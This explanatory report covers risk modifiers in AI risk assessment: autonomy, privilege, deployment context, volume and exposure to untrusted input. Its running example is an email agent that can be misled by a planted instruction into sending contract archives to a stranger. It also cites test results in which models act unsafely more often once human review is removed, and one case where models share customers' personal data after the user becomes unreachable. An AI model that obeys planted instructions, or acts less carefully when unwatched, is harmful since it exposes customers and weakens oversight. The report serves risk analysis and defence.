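# Risk modifiers in AI risk assessment: how deployment context, autonomy and privilege change the estimate of a harm

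## What a risk modifier is and which part of a risk it changes

A risk modifier is a circumstance that changes how likely, severe or frequent a given harm is, but is neither the harm nor its cause. Assessors of AI systems need modifiers to record how the risk from a model depends on where and how it is used. Companies build the same model into chat windows, hospital scheduling software and programs that move money. A flaw that only annoys people in a chat window can empty an account if the model controls payments.

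The difference matters most for AI agents. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) report in *The AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 67 such systems, that no definition of "AI agent" is widely accepted. They look instead for a mix of properties: the system can reach a goal without exact instructions, acts as though it is pursuing that goal, plans over many steps, and affects the world with little or no human mediation. For assessing risk, it is enough to define an AI agent as an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, which are software functions that read or change things outside the system. As Casper and colleagues point out, a chatbot usually causes harm through a person who acts on its output, while an agent can cause harm directly.

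### One flaw in two settings

Consider an agent that handles email for an office worker and has a well-known flaw. It can't reliably tell its user's instructions from email text that only looks like an instruction, so a stranger can mislead it by emailing it.

At first the agent sees only the current conversation and may only draft replies. If a stranger sends a message with a planted instruction to hand over contract terms, the result is at worst a strange draft, which the worker deletes. If the company then lets the same agent send mail and read the whole archive, the same message can make it search ten years of correspondence for contracts and send them to an outside address before anyone looks.

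To take invented numbers, suppose a test finds that the agent obeys 2 of every 100 planted instructions, and that 50 messages with such instructions arrive in a year. The drafting agent and the sending agent would then each obey about one planted instruction a year. If the worker catches nine bad drafts in ten, the drafting agent leaks something about once in ten years, and the leak contains one conversation at most. The sending agent leaks something about once a year, and the leak may contain everything.

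Two modifiers changed in this example, autonomy and privilege. Autonomy is how far the system may act without a person approving or reviewing the action. Removing the worker's review made a leak ten times as likely per hostile message. Privilege is what the system's permissions and tools allow it to read, change or trigger. Access to the archive made each leak larger. Permission to send mail is also a privilege, but an agent with that permission may still need a person's approval before it sends a message.

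*Recursive Governance* (2026), a scoring framework with examples from finance, scores impact and autonomy on separate scales. The impact score runs from 1, for read-only retrieval, to 10, for direct write access to a trading system or a credit-decision engine. The autonomy score runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. However, the description of impact level 10 also specifies that no human confirms the action, so a missing approval step can raise both scores.

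*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for tiered access to advanced AI, makes a similar mistake. It correctly says that, of two equally capable systems, the one with more freedom to act alone may be far more dangerous, but the reason it gives is that autonomy multiplies the consequence of any single misuse or malfunction. That is true of an agent that keeps working for hours after its first mistake. For the email agent, autonomy mainly changes the chance that a mistaken email is sent, and the consequence depends on what the agent can read.

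### Harm, hazard and two definitions of risk

Harm is the damage itself, which in this example is an outsider reading confidential mail. *Risk, Hazard and Harm*, an article on the vocabulary, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, using the wording of the machinery-safety standard ISO 12100. Security specialists usually divide the hazard into a threat (the stranger's message) and a vulnerability (the agent's tendency to follow it).

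Two definitions of risk are in common use. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, which may be good or bad. The other definition comes from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), also known as Guide 51, defines risk as a combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The EU AI Act's definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, uses almost the same words. This wording dates from at least 1999, since Electropedia's *risk* (2013) quotes it from that year's edition of the guide.

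Leone de Castris argues in *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations* that the two formulas, which look nearly interchangeable, come from different points of view: NIST and the ISO management standards take the organisation's, while Guide 51 and the AI Act take that of the people a product may hurt. The classification is a little unfair to NIST, whose text lists individuals, communities and the planet among those who may suffer harm. But the distinction matters for modifiers. A contract that shifts liability to a supplier lowers the company's expected loss from a leaked archive but does not reduce the harm to the customers whose letters are in it. Whether the contract counts as a modifier therefore depends on whose harm the assessor is estimating.

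Severity is how bad the harm is when it occurs, including how many people or things it affects and whether anyone can undo it. The risk lexicon of the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) describes a European scheme with four severity categories, based on factors such as whether a person can recover from the injury. If the email agent leaks information, the harm is less severe when someone can recall the message unread than when a competitor has already copied it.

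### Likelihood is not frequency

Neither definition mentions frequency, and assessments go wrong when they treat it as part of likelihood. Suppose an agent makes a harmful error in 1 of every 10,000 actions. At 5,000 actions a day, it makes one error every two days on average, or about 180 a year. At 50 actions a day, it makes one every 200 days on average.

Likelihood is a probability, so it needs a unit: per task, per attack, per year. Frequency is an expected count over a period, the likelihood per opportunity (p) times the number of opportunities (n). The two connect, and if errors are independent of one another the probability of at least one in n actions is

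1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which gives 39% for one day of 5,000 actions and more than 99.999% for a month of them. After that the likelihood has nowhere to go. Ten times the volume means 150 errors a month where there were 15, and "at least one error this month" is still simply certain for practical purposes. An assessor who writes "almost certain" in both cases has lost a factor of ten.

The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful for software, which tends to repeat the same mistake. One bad template can produce 300 wrong invoices in an afternoon and then none for a year. Such clustering doesn't change the expected number of errors, but it makes the formula above overstate the chance that a given month contains one.

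NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30), a 2012 manual for US federal information systems, sensibly separates an event's likelihood from its frequency. It ties likelihood to a specific time frame, such as the next six months, and says the assessor can consider frequency if the event is almost certain to happen within that time. The OPSS lexicon makes a similar distinction between the risk per unit of exposure and the population's level of exposure.

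Severity scores can hide frequency too. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* grades reported incidents in 13 categories of harm, on five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. According to its documentation, a scale for single incidents doesn't capture harms that build up over many events. An agent that loses one customer's appointment every other day might never produce an incident above the lowest levels.

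### Where a modifier ends and a cause or a control begins

A rough way to tell a modifier from a cause is to ask whether the harm would still be possible without it. The email agent can leak the current conversation even without access to the archive, so that access is a modifier. This particular leak can't happen if the agent stops following instructions from strangers, so its tendency to follow them is the vulnerability.

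*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a method for testing agents in altered scenarios, makes roughly the same distinction. One of its six "risk mechanisms", intensity, concerns what the action itself does. A leak of passwords and a scheduling error, for example, differ in intensity wherever they happen. The other five are conditions around the action: how many it affects, how defenceless they are, how much else depends on the affected component, and whether anyone can intercept or reverse the action. In the vocabulary of modifiers, intensity is part of the statement of the harm, and the other five are modifiers.

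The email agent shows how such conditions attach to different parts of one risk.

| Circumstance | Part of the risk that it changes |
|---|---|
| The company publishes the agent's address, so more strangers write to it | Frequency, through the number of hostile messages |
| The worker reviews each message before it goes out | Likelihood that a misled agent causes a leak |
| The agent can read the whole archive | Severity of each leak |
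| Outgoing mail waits ten minutes, during which the worker can cancel it | Likelihood, since a cancelled message harms nobody |
| The company can make a recipient delete what arrived | Severity, since it may undo part of the harm |

The test fails at the extremes. An agent with no access to mail can't leak it, whatever its flaws, so a modifier at its lowest setting has the same effect as removing the cause. NIST's 2012 guide gives the similar example of an organisation without database software, which is not susceptible to attacks on databases. Excess privilege is also ambiguous in practice. A security auditor who finds that a drafting agent can read the archive will probably report a vulnerability, while a risk assessor will record the same fact as a modifier of severity.

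Controls are harder to separate from modifiers. A control is a measure taken to reduce a risk, such as an approval step or a spending cap. Inherent risk is the risk before the assessor counts controls, and residual risk is what remains afterwards. An assessor can count human approval at either stage. Describing the drafting agent as a system with low autonomy makes approval a modifier, while describing it as an agent with an approval step makes approval a control. Leone de Castris does both, describing supervision as a common measure against the risks of automation but also listing human oversight among the sources of risk, because a supervisor may lack skill or attention.

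With the invented numbers above, the inherent risk is 0.1 leaks a year if approval is treated as a modifier. If approval is treated as a control that catches nine in ten leaks, the inherent risk is 1 leak a year and the residual risk is 0.1, so both methods give the same final estimate. But an assessor who counts approval twice, first by lowering the estimate for low autonomy and then by subtracting 90% for the approval step, gets 0.01, which looks reasonable but is ten times too low.

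So approval should be counted only once. If someone can switch the approval step off, it usually belongs in the control column, because the estimate of 1 leak a year without approval then stays on record. Assessors also then have to explain how they know that the worker catches nine in ten. GovTech's *For AI Developers*, guidance from Singapore's government technology agency, tells teams to look for scenarios in which harm can still occur despite the controls, such as a tired worker approving everything at the end of the day.

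### A name without a standard, and two older precedents

"Risk modifier" is not a standardised term. Shang and colleagues use the term "mechanisms", and Leone de Castris uses "risk-determining factors". Security scoring systems such as CVSS, the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities, and AIVSS, OWASP's extension of it to AI agents, assign points for similar circumstances. Process safety engineers multiply by probabilities they call "conditional modifiers".

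When AI assessors do use the word "modifier", they may mean something else by it. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025), a scoring framework for AI systems, applies it to contextual sensitivity, governance tier, technical exposure, deployment environment and residual risk. Residual risk is normally the result of an assessment, but *CORTEX* uses it as an input. The framework also adds its modifiers to a base score. In its example of a general-purpose chatbot, a harm with a likelihood of 0 still scores 0.438 on a scale that ends at 1, entirely because of the modifiers. This is partly defensible because the framework derives likelihood from incident records, and a zero may only mean that nobody has reported a case yet. But a modifier as this report defines it changes the risk of a particular harm, so it has no effect where that risk is truly zero.

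The practice is much older than AI agents. NIST's 2012 guide has assessors consider "predisposing conditions" alongside vulnerabilities. These are conditions in an organisation, a system or its surroundings that raise or lower the likelihood that a threat event, once it has begun, ends in harm. For example, a stand-alone computer with no outside network connection is less likely to be exposed to an attack over the network. The guide's other example, a building in a flood-prone region, fits the definition less well, because the location mostly affects how often floods occur rather than whether they cause harm. Predisposing conditions are narrower than risk modifiers because they affect only likelihood, and the guide covers the size of the harm separately, under impact.

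Car makers use a fuller version in ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles. Kugler Maag, an automotive consultancy, illustrates it with headlights that go out while someone is driving on a winding country road in the dark. Engineers rate that event on severity (how bad the injury could be), exposure (how often the driving situation arises) and controllability (whether someone can avert the injury). The same failure at noon would need a repair but pose little danger.

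The car standard accounts for the road and the driver, whereas a failure-rate limit is the same on every road. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, sets such a limit. Software at one of its stricter levels must have a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 10 million per hour of continuous operation, as Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* explains. For the email agent, the rough counterparts of the road and the driver are how often hostile messages arrive and whether a worker has the chance to stop a bad reply.

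### Why a test of the model is not yet a risk estimate

Developers often publish a figure for how frequently a model misbehaves in testing, and it is tempting to read that figure as the risk. Some metrics even carry the name. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports a measure called "risk" that multiplies the probability that an agent violates a constraint by the expected severity of the violation:

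Risk = (1 − Compliance) × (1 − Harm)

The harm scale is reversed here, so 1 means no harm. The formula matches the textbook definition, but both factors describe the benchmark's tasks. An agent that breaks a rule in 2% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.01 whether a company lets it only draft emails or also send them. Estimating leaks per year from that score also requires the number of hostile messages, the chance that a person intervenes, and the contents of the archive.

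Those quantities are not enough, because the agent's behaviour also changes with its situation, so the test result can't be treated as a constant and multiplied by local conditions. Shang and colleagues took 157 recorded agent runs, built 1,249 test items from them, many with one condition altered, and had 20 models write the next step at a critical moment. The most advanced models acted unsafely in 5–7% of items where there was a safe way to fulfil the request, and in 27–40% of items where there was none. A single "unsafe rate" for such a model therefore depends largely on the mix of items in the test.

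They also altered scenarios so that nobody could review the action before it took effect. Of the cases that had been safe in the original scenario, 52.3% became unsafe. This figure can't be used as a multiplier for accidents, because the models only wrote down actions and nothing ran, other language models judged the results (with a check against human judgements), and the count left out any cases that went from unsafe to safe. Some actions may also have become unsafe only because the review was removed, with no change in what the model did. Either way, a good result from an agent under review gives an assessor only weak evidence about the same agent without review.

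NIST warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in operation. It adds that a developer often won't know how others will use its system, and that a deployer may not recognise that its own use brings different risks. The developer has the test results, while the deployer knows the volume of use, the permissions and the people affected. Deployers have often had little information from developers. At the end of 2024, Casper and colleagues found public information on internal safety evaluations for 5 of the 67 agents they examined, and on external evaluations for 6.

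## Stating the base scenario and choosing the modifiers

The assessor, whether developer or deployer, must first describe one harm precisely enough to estimate it. This description, the base scenario, specifies who or what triggers the harm, what the AI system does, who is harmed, the reference conditions, and the unit of time or use for the estimate. The assessor then adds modifiers, which are changes to the reference conditions.

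For the email agent, a bad base scenario would be "The agent may leak confidential data". Nobody can estimate that. It covers everything from a colleague's phone number in a reply to ten years of contracts in a competitor's inbox. It also leaves open whether the agent can send mail, so an assessor who later adds a modifier for autonomy can't know whether the first estimate already included it. A better version reads:

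> A stranger emails the agent a planted instruction, and the agent reveals a customer's contract terms to the stranger. The victim is the customer. The agent sees only the current conversation and can only draft replies, and a worker reviews every draft. About 50 such emails arrive each year. The estimate is in leaks per year.

With the invented numbers used earlier, the estimate is 0.1 leaks a year. Assessors can now adjust this estimate for each proposed change, whether the company wants to drop the review, open the archive or publish the agent's address.

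An assessor may choose any reference conditions, but it is easiest to start from those of an existing test. Suppose an agent obeyed 2 in 100 planted instructions in a test where it had access to the whole archive. The reference conditions should then include that access, even if the company plans to withhold it, and withholding it becomes the modifier. If the assessor takes the figure from one configuration and the description from another, the base estimate is for a system that nobody tested.

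The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies that adopt agents, has them specify tools, memory and approval points before they settle the risk class, because the same agent can present very different risks depending on whether it can send messages outside the company, change records, export data or trigger payments. The playbook also calls for a "misuse boundary statement", which describes the conditions that would put the deployment outside its intended use. A base scenario could usefully end with a similar statement. For the email agent, it might be that the estimate no longer applies if anyone connects the agent to something other than email.

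One agent usually needs several scenarios. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists five kinds of bad outcome that can suggest scenarios: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. A modifier that matters a great deal in one scenario may hardly matter in another. For example, access to the open web exposes an agent to planted instructions but has little effect on the chance that it books an appointment on the wrong date.

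For scenarios with an attacker, IMDA recommends threat modelling (writing out the steps an attacker might take) and taint tracing (mapping how untrusted data can move through the system). With the email agent, an assessor would follow the stranger's text from the inbox into the draft and on to any tool the agent can call. Neither method finds harms that need no attacker, such as when the agent, acting within its permissions, sends the intended customer the wrong price.

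### Anchoring the severity levels

Most assessments rate severity in levels, and people read words like "major" differently. The assessor should therefore describe each level before rating anything. For the leaked contract terms, four levels might look like this:

| Level | What happens to the customer |
|---|---|
| 1 | The stranger learns nothing that the customer would mind a competitor knowing |
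| 2 | Sensitive terms leak, but the customer loses no money |
| 3 | One customer loses money or a deal |
| 4 | Many customers lose money or deals, or one goes out of business |

The severity levels are ordinal. They only rank harms, so level 4 doesn't mean twice as bad as level 2, and an average of levels means little. An assessor who wants to multiply severity by likelihood needs an amount alongside the level, such as money lost per leak.

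The descriptions of the severity levels concern the victim and leave out the agent's features. If level 4 read "the agent can change the contract archive", the severity would already include the agent's privilege, and a modifier for privilege would count it twice. The impact scale in *Recursive Governance* has this fault.

Concrete cases make good anchors too. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, scored each type of internal IT ticket before letting an agent handle any of them. The scores reflected how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, including password resets and access requests, fell in the lowest tier. The agent acts on these once the user confirms, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix.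 The agent doesn't handle the last 10%, which includes production deployments and changes to security or permissions.

Named examples like these help different people put the same ticket in the same tier, but the labels in the Dayos tiers can mislead. Access requests sit in the lowest tier and permission modifications in the highest, yet granting an access request normally modifies a permission. Password resets count as fully reversible because the company can reset the password again. But if an impostor requested the first reset, a second one doesn't undo what the impostor has already read, and the "user" who confirmed the action was the impostor. Rating the worst plausible outcome of a written scenario is safer than rating the name of a task. The case study gives no error rates, so readers can't check whether the tiers match the harm that occurred.

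### Four published lists of candidates

Once the assessor has a scenario and a severity scale, they can ask which circumstances would change the estimate. They can draw candidates from four published lists, each with a different purpose.

Singapore's list is the closest to a working tool for deployers. According to the digital ministry's launch statement of 22 January, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The January edition of IMDA's framework had five factors for impact and three for likelihood. Version 1.5, published on 20 May and updated on 5 June, keeps all eight and adds two for likelihood: whether an external party provides or operates the agent, and how complex the whole system is. The factor for sensitive data now also includes agents with persistent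 memory, and the one for reversibility includes actions that trigger later obligations, such as a contract or a sale.

The World Economic Forum's white paper *AI Agents in Action* (27 November 2025), which preceded the playbook of the same name, classifies agents by seven dimensions: function, role (specialist or generalist), predictability, autonomy, authority, use case and environment (summarised in Larsen, 2025, *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*). Assessors then use the resulting profile to judge the agent's risk.

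Article 7(2) of the EU AI Act sets out eleven criteria with a narrower legal function. The Act attaches strict duties to the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and Article 7 lets the European Commission add or modify uses within the areas the annex covers. A new use must pose a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed, and the Commission must apply the eleven criteria when it makes that comparison. A company may borrow the criteria, but a system that scores badly on all eleven doesn't become high-risk in law as a result. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July delayed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

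The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary and helps model developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only the most capable models and lists sources of "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from such models. The chapter divides these sources into three groups. The first is capabilities, which are what a model can do, such as carrying out cyberattacks. The second is propensities, which are what it tends to do, such as making things up or resisting changes to its goals. The third combines affordances, which are what its surroundings make available to it, such as tools, with other outside conditions, such as the number of users.

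Of the four lists, only Singapore's is already sorted, with its items grouped under impact and likelihood. The table below sorts all four using the earlier definitions of likelihood, severity and frequency. A dash means that a list has no separate item for that circumstance.

| Circumstance | Term that it moves | Singapore, version 1.5 | Seven dimensions | Article 7(2) | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
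| Purpose and sector | Severity | Domain and use case | Function; use case | Intended purpose | – |
| Data within reach | Severity | Access to sensitive data | – | Nature and amount of data | – |
| Permissions and tools | Severity, sometimes likelihood | Scope of actions; access to external systems | Authority | – | Access to tools, computing power and physical systems |
| Reversibility | Severity | Reversibility of actions | – | Ease of correcting or reversing the outcome | – |
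| People affected | Severity | – | – | Extent of harm; dependence on the outcome; imbalance of power | Vulnerability of affected groups |
| Freedom to act without a person | Likelihood | Level of autonomy | Autonomy | Autonomy and possibility of human override | Level of human oversight |
| Complexity | Likelihood | Task complexity; system complexity | Role; environment | – | Interactions with other AI systems |
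| Reliability of the model | Likelihood, often already in the test result | – | Predictability | – | Propensities |
| Outside supplier | Likelihood, or only the certainty of the estimate | Agent provided or operated by an external party | – | – | – |
| Exposure to attackers | Frequency of attempts | Access to external systems | – | – | Number and motivation of malicious actors |
| Volume of use | Frequency | – | – | Extent of use | Number of users; scalability |
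| Items that are not modifiers | None: evidence, benefits, controls or causes | – | – | Past harm; benefits; existing legal protection | Capabilities |

Autonomy is the only circumstance that appears in all four lists, but its meaning varies among them. In Article 7(2) and the Code, it depends on how far people can oversee or override the system. In Singapore's factor table, it depends on whether the agent plans its own workflow or follows a set procedure. IMDA elsewhere treats human involvement as the other half of autonomy and describes several levels of it, but the factor table leaves it out. A deployer who relied on the table alone would record low autonomy for an agent that follows a strict procedure with nobody watching.

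The omissions are more serious. Singapore's factors and the Forum's seven dimensions, the two lists meant for deployers of agents, have no item for volume of use or for the people affected. Volume can easily matter more than everything else in the table. IMDA discusses speed and volume in its chapter on systemic risks, but mostly because agents can make decisions faster than humans can oversee them. Article 7(2) has no item for tools or permissions, which is understandable because its criteria suit systems that make decisions about people better than agents that act on other software.

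Reversibility is missing from the seven dimensions and from the Code's list of risk sources, although the Code mentions it among the characteristics of systemic risks. The World Economic Forum corrects its own omission in the 2026 playbook with a register of "consequential events", which records whether each event is reversible, what check it needs and who approves it.

A deployer could reasonably start from Singapore's list and add volume and the people affected from Article 7(2). The Code is less useful here because much of it describes the model. For example, a tendency to follow planted instructions is part of the cause in the email scenario, and the 2-in-100 figure already measures it. None of the four lists gives effect sizes, so they help an assessor notice a circumstance but not estimate how much it changes the risk.

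### Circumstances that the assessor can and cannot change

In *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI Systems*, a proposal written for the Council of Europe, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2022) distinguish circumstantial risk factors from modifiable ones. The four lists don't make this distinction. Circumstantial factors come with the setting and lie outside the project team's own practices. Modifiable factors arise from how the team designs, builds or deploys the system, so the team can change them.

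When an agent manages hospital appointments, the patients' frailty is a circumstantial factor, and the agent's permission to cancel appointments without asking is a modifiable one. An assessment that rates both "high" and adds the ratings hides the fact that the hospital could withdraw the permission immediately but can do nothing about the frailty. The obvious way to treat a modifiable factor is to change it. If the factor is circumstantial, the team has to compensate elsewhere, for example by having a nurse confirm every cancellation, or keep the agent out of that setting.

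Many of the modifiers that matter most for agents can be changed. Larsen describes autonomy and authority as design choices rather than inherent properties of a system. IMDA recommends limiting both by giving agents only the tools and data that the task needs, having them follow set procedures for routine work, and using self-contained environments for risky jobs such as running code.

Whether a factor is modifiable or circumstantial also depends on who is assessing the risk. The model's tendency to follow planted instructions is modifiable for its developer, who can retrain it, but nearly circumstantial for a small company that rents it. The hospital can't make its patients less frail, but it can choose to start with routine eye tests instead of chemotherapy. An assessment should therefore record whether each factor can be changed, and by whom.

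### Three tests for admitting a modifier

An assessor should include a modifier only if it changes a named term in the estimate, somebody can observe it, and the estimate doesn't already include it. These tests matter because an assessor with a table of a dozen modifiers may be tempted to use them all.

To identify which term of the estimate a modifier changes, the assessor writes down the path from the circumstance to the harm. Web access, for example, lets more hostile text reach the agent, which raises the frequency of attacks. Singapore's "access to external systems" counts as a modifier by two paths, because hostile text can come in and data can go out to third parties. The case for counting the use of an outside supplier is weaker. IMDA includes it because a deployer may see and control less of a third party's agent, but poor visibility only makes the estimate less certain and doesn't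 by itself make the agent err more often. A specific fact, such as a contract that lets the supplier replace the model without notice, would provide a path. The benefits in Article 7(2) are not modifiers, because they affect the decision to accept a risk but don't change the size of the harm.

A modifier is observable if two people who look at the same deployment would record the same value. Anyone can check in the settings whether an agent may send mail outside the company. "Complexity of the environment" is much harder to rate consistently. Larsen calls a robot vacuum cleaner's environment relatively simple, while the white paper he summarises rates it as moderate, even though both come from the same institution. Two departments rating a customer-service desk are unlikely to agree either. The assessor can replace the vague item with facts that bear on the scenario, such as how many outside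 websites the agent reads and whether strangers can write to it.

Failing the last test is called double counting, where one circumstance changes the estimate twice by the same path. This is easy to do with Singapore's factors. IMDA gives nearly the same reason for including autonomy and task complexity: each makes the agent less predictable and errors more likely. It then says that system complexity can result from a combination of other factors, such as complex tasks with greater autonomy.

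Suppose an agent answers outside requests for company data, and the harm is that it releases something that the company's policy forbids. Under a set procedure it takes 5 steps per request. Assume, generously to the arithmetic, that it makes a mistake in 1% of steps, that mistakes are independent and that any mistake causes a wrongful release. The likelihood per request is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

The company now wants the agent to plan its own route, and in trials it takes 20 steps:

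1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18.2%

The likelihood has risen by a factor of about 3.7. The added autonomy caused this rise through the extra steps, so task complexity and autonomy describe the same change. An assessor working down the list might multiply by 3.7 for task complexity, because there are more steps, and by 3.7 again for autonomy, because the agent chooses them. That counts the same change twice and gives about 68%. Multiplying a third time, for system complexity, gives an impossible probability of about 250%.

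The assessor can spot the mistake because the result is impossible. On a scale where each factor adds points, the same mistake would produce a high score that looks normal.

To find the overlap, the assessor can ask what a modifier would still change if the others stayed fixed. Here, the assessor would compare the error rate per step in the two versions of the agent. If the rate rises from 1% to 1.5% when the agent plans for itself, autonomy has an effect beyond the number of steps, and the likelihood becomes 1 − 0.985²⁰, or about 26%. If the rate stays at 1%, the number of steps already accounts for the effect of autonomy.

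Double counting can also occur at the end of a calculation. In the Forum's white paper, assessors consider autonomy and authority when they estimate probability and impact. In its example of an autonomous vehicle, they then weight the combined score for autonomy and authority, which counts both factors twice unless the first estimates left them out.

### How developers choose and rank risks

Few teams seem to work this way. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams, who had all built agents for users and had some experience addressing the agents' risks. Before the interview, each developer rated how relevant known agent risks were to their product. The researchers picked five of the relevant risks at random, and the developer ranked them and explained the order. Each developer then took one risk that their team had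 tried to reduce and diagrammed its causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and the controls in between.

When they ranked risks, the developers mostly talked about consequences for the product. They mentioned how well the agent does its task (14 of the 35), whether users would adopt it (13), failures in live use (12), legal compliance (11) and fit with business goals (9). One put off dealing with the risk that the agent exploits its users' trust because that risk lay further along the product's road map. These consequences are mostly losses to the company, so a harm to outsiders moves up the ranking only if it also hurts the company.

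Lee and colleagues conclude that developers paid less attention to broader harms such as lost jobs and lost privacy. Their counts give mixed support for this on privacy, since 14 developers worried about agents leaking intellectual property or personal information. But the worry was often commercial. One developer ranked the exposure of personal data highly because clients are always concerned about it.

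The developers also ranked risks by how ready they were to deal with them. Fourteen considered how robust the agent's components were, which is a fair modifier of likelihood if tests support it. Nine considered how hard a fix would be, and one ranked leaks of proprietary data high because nobody yet fully understood how to prevent them. It makes sense to start early on a problem that is hard to fix, but the difficulty doesn't make a leak more likely or more harmful today. If a single ranking combines difficulty with likelihood and harm, a manager can't tell whether the top item is the most dangerous or just the hardest to fix.

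The interviews suggest that modifiable factors are harder to change than the name implies. Developers limited tools, required approvals and replaced free planning with set workflows, but 12 of the 35 described a trade-off between such limits and the agent's performance. One said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Fifteen said they had little control over some risks because another team owned the component or the risk fell outside their role.

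The counts show how many people raised a theme in an open conversation, so they don't measure the share of developers who hold a view. All the participants worked for one company, and the selection favoured people already concerned with risk, so the sample is probably more careful than the industry as a whole. Even in this group, 10 of 35 struggled to assess risk at all. They lacked agreed right answers to test against, examples from their own field, and tests that resembled live use. One developer, whose agent handled legal and compliance questions, said there was almost no way to tell whether an answer was correct.

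## Deployment context: where, for whom and at what volume the system runs

An agent's deployment context is the sector it is used in, its users, its inputs, its volume of use and the systems it connects to. Developers want tests that resemble live use because this context changes both how often the agent makes mistakes and how much damage they do. Researchers have measured only a few of these effects. For the others, an assessor has to work out how each circumstance could lead to harm.

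### Sector and the people affected

In one AURA-Eval scenario by Shang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight while video-editing software is running on it. In another version, the user makes the same request, but the agent finds an intensive-care monitor. A mistaken shutdown would lose someone an evening's work in the first version and might kill a patient in the second.

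The sector in which a system runs mostly changes the severity of a harm. But sector is a crude label, since "healthcare" covers both an agent that orders vegetables for a hospital canteen and one that adjusts drug doses. An assessor learns more by asking what depends on the agent's output, and how soon. Shutting down a machine that a patient needs at that moment is as dangerous in a private home as in a hospital.

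The vulnerability of the people affected changes both the severity and the likelihood of harm. Suppose an agent wrongly cancels 20 appointments a year at each of two clinics, an eye clinic and a memory clinic, and every affected patient gets a text message about it. At the eye clinic, 18 of the 20 patients notice and rebook, but at the memory clinic only 8 do. The eye clinic then has 2 missed appointments and the memory clinic has 12, although the agent performs equally well at both. If a missed appointment also does more harm to a patient with dementia, the assessor has to count that separately, under severity. A single entry such as "vulnerable users: high" tends to capture only one of these effects.

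### Whether agents take more care when the stakes are higher

A sensible clerk double-checks before emailing the whole company. If agents also took more care when a mistake would be more serious, the likelihood of a mistake would fall as its severity rose, and an assessor could allow for that. AURA-Eval gives some evidence on whether they do. It alters one condition in a recorded agent run and has a model write the next step.

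In the recorded runs, the danger arises from ordinary use, with no attacker. Shang and colleagues cut each run at the moment the danger first appears, and cut some again just before the harmful action. A language model then rewrites one condition, such as the number of recipients, and a panel of models discards the rewrite if it changes anything else that matters.

When the agent had no safe way to do what the user asked, the models acted unsafely in 60% of items with altered oversight, 57% with altered scale, 41% with an altered target and 38% with altered harm intensity. These figures don't measure the effects of the four conditions, because they don't include how the models behaved before the change.

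Of the 78 cases that were safe in the original scenario, 14 (17.9%) became unsafe when the scale changed, compared with 52.3% when review was removed. Scale therefore seems to have a much smaller effect than oversight, although its unsafe rate is nearly as high. The scenarios that suit a change of scale were probably hard to begin with.

The 14 cases are still evidence against lowering the estimated likelihood of harm on the assumption that an agent will notice the stakes. Even if a model acted exactly as before, and its action became unsafe only because it now reached more people, the model did not take more care.

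These numbers are rough. With 78 cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 28%. Three judge models labelled the actions. When Shang and colleagues compared a panel of five judge models with human labellers, the panel matched the human label on 66 of 84 actions, so the gap between 41% and 38% is too small to be meaningful.

In one case study, the models' behaviour itself changed with context. They at first withheld customers' personal data from an outside party, but sent it once the user had approved the sharing in advance and become unreachable. Arguably, they were only following the user's instructions. The effect on a risk estimate is the same, because the models no longer asked before sending the data.

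### Exposure to untrusted input

An agent's vulnerability to planted instructions matters only where strangers can put text in front of it. A coding agent may read public code, documentation and bug reports. A browser agent reads whatever a web page contains, including adverts and comments, and an agent that operates a whole computer reads anything that appears on the screen. Greater exposure brings in more hostile text. It can also change the likelihood of harm, because a long web page gives an attacker more room to hide an instruction than a short form field does.

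If the company publishes the email agent's address and the number of planted instructions rises from 50 to 500 a year, an agent that obeys 2 in 100 obeys about ten a year instead of one. This assumes that the new attackers are no more skilled or persistent than the old ones. A determined attacker who sends 50 differently worded emails would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

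if the attempts are independent. They may not be. Fifty copies of the same text may all fail, while an attacker who learns from each reply may need only ten tries. A success rate for planted instructions therefore means little without the setting, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place.

Developers publish results of this kind in the system cards that accompany new models, but the headline findings mostly compare models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as or better than Claude Opus 5 on every test of prompt injection, the usual name for planting instructions. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Such findings help a deployer choose a model, but they don't measure how much risk a company adds by moving the same model from a mailbox to a browser.

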